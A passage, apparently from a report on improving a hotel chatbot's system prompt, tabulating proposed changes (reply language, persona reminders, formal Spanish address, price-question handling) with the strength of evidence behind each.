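Only some of these changes have evidence behind them:

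| Change | Evidence | What it should improve |
|---|---|---|
| Name the reply language | Good: close to perfect for all five models in OLA | Language |
| Update the language every turn | Weak: one developer's report | Language |
| Say "appears to be" | Indirect: softer hints were safer in speech | Language, after a wrong guess |
| Allow requests for another language | Mixed: OLA's more detailed rules helped some models and hurt others | Language |
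| Repeat the current rules every turn | Moderate: small models and English formatting rules | Other rules |
| Repeat the name | Indirect: reminders restored the default assistant persona | Persona |
| Specify *usted* | None | Formal address |
| Say what to do when a guest asks for a price | None | Price rule |

The two changes that lack evidence take little effort and leave the model fewer decisions to make. Specifying *usted* clarifies what "formally" means in Spanish, and the sentence about the reservations desk lets the model offer the guest something besides a refusal. The hotel could test either change by sending the same Spanish messages with and without it.

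The hotel should not ask Marta to write out her rules or explain her choice of language before she answers, because both requests tended to make models do worse in tests.
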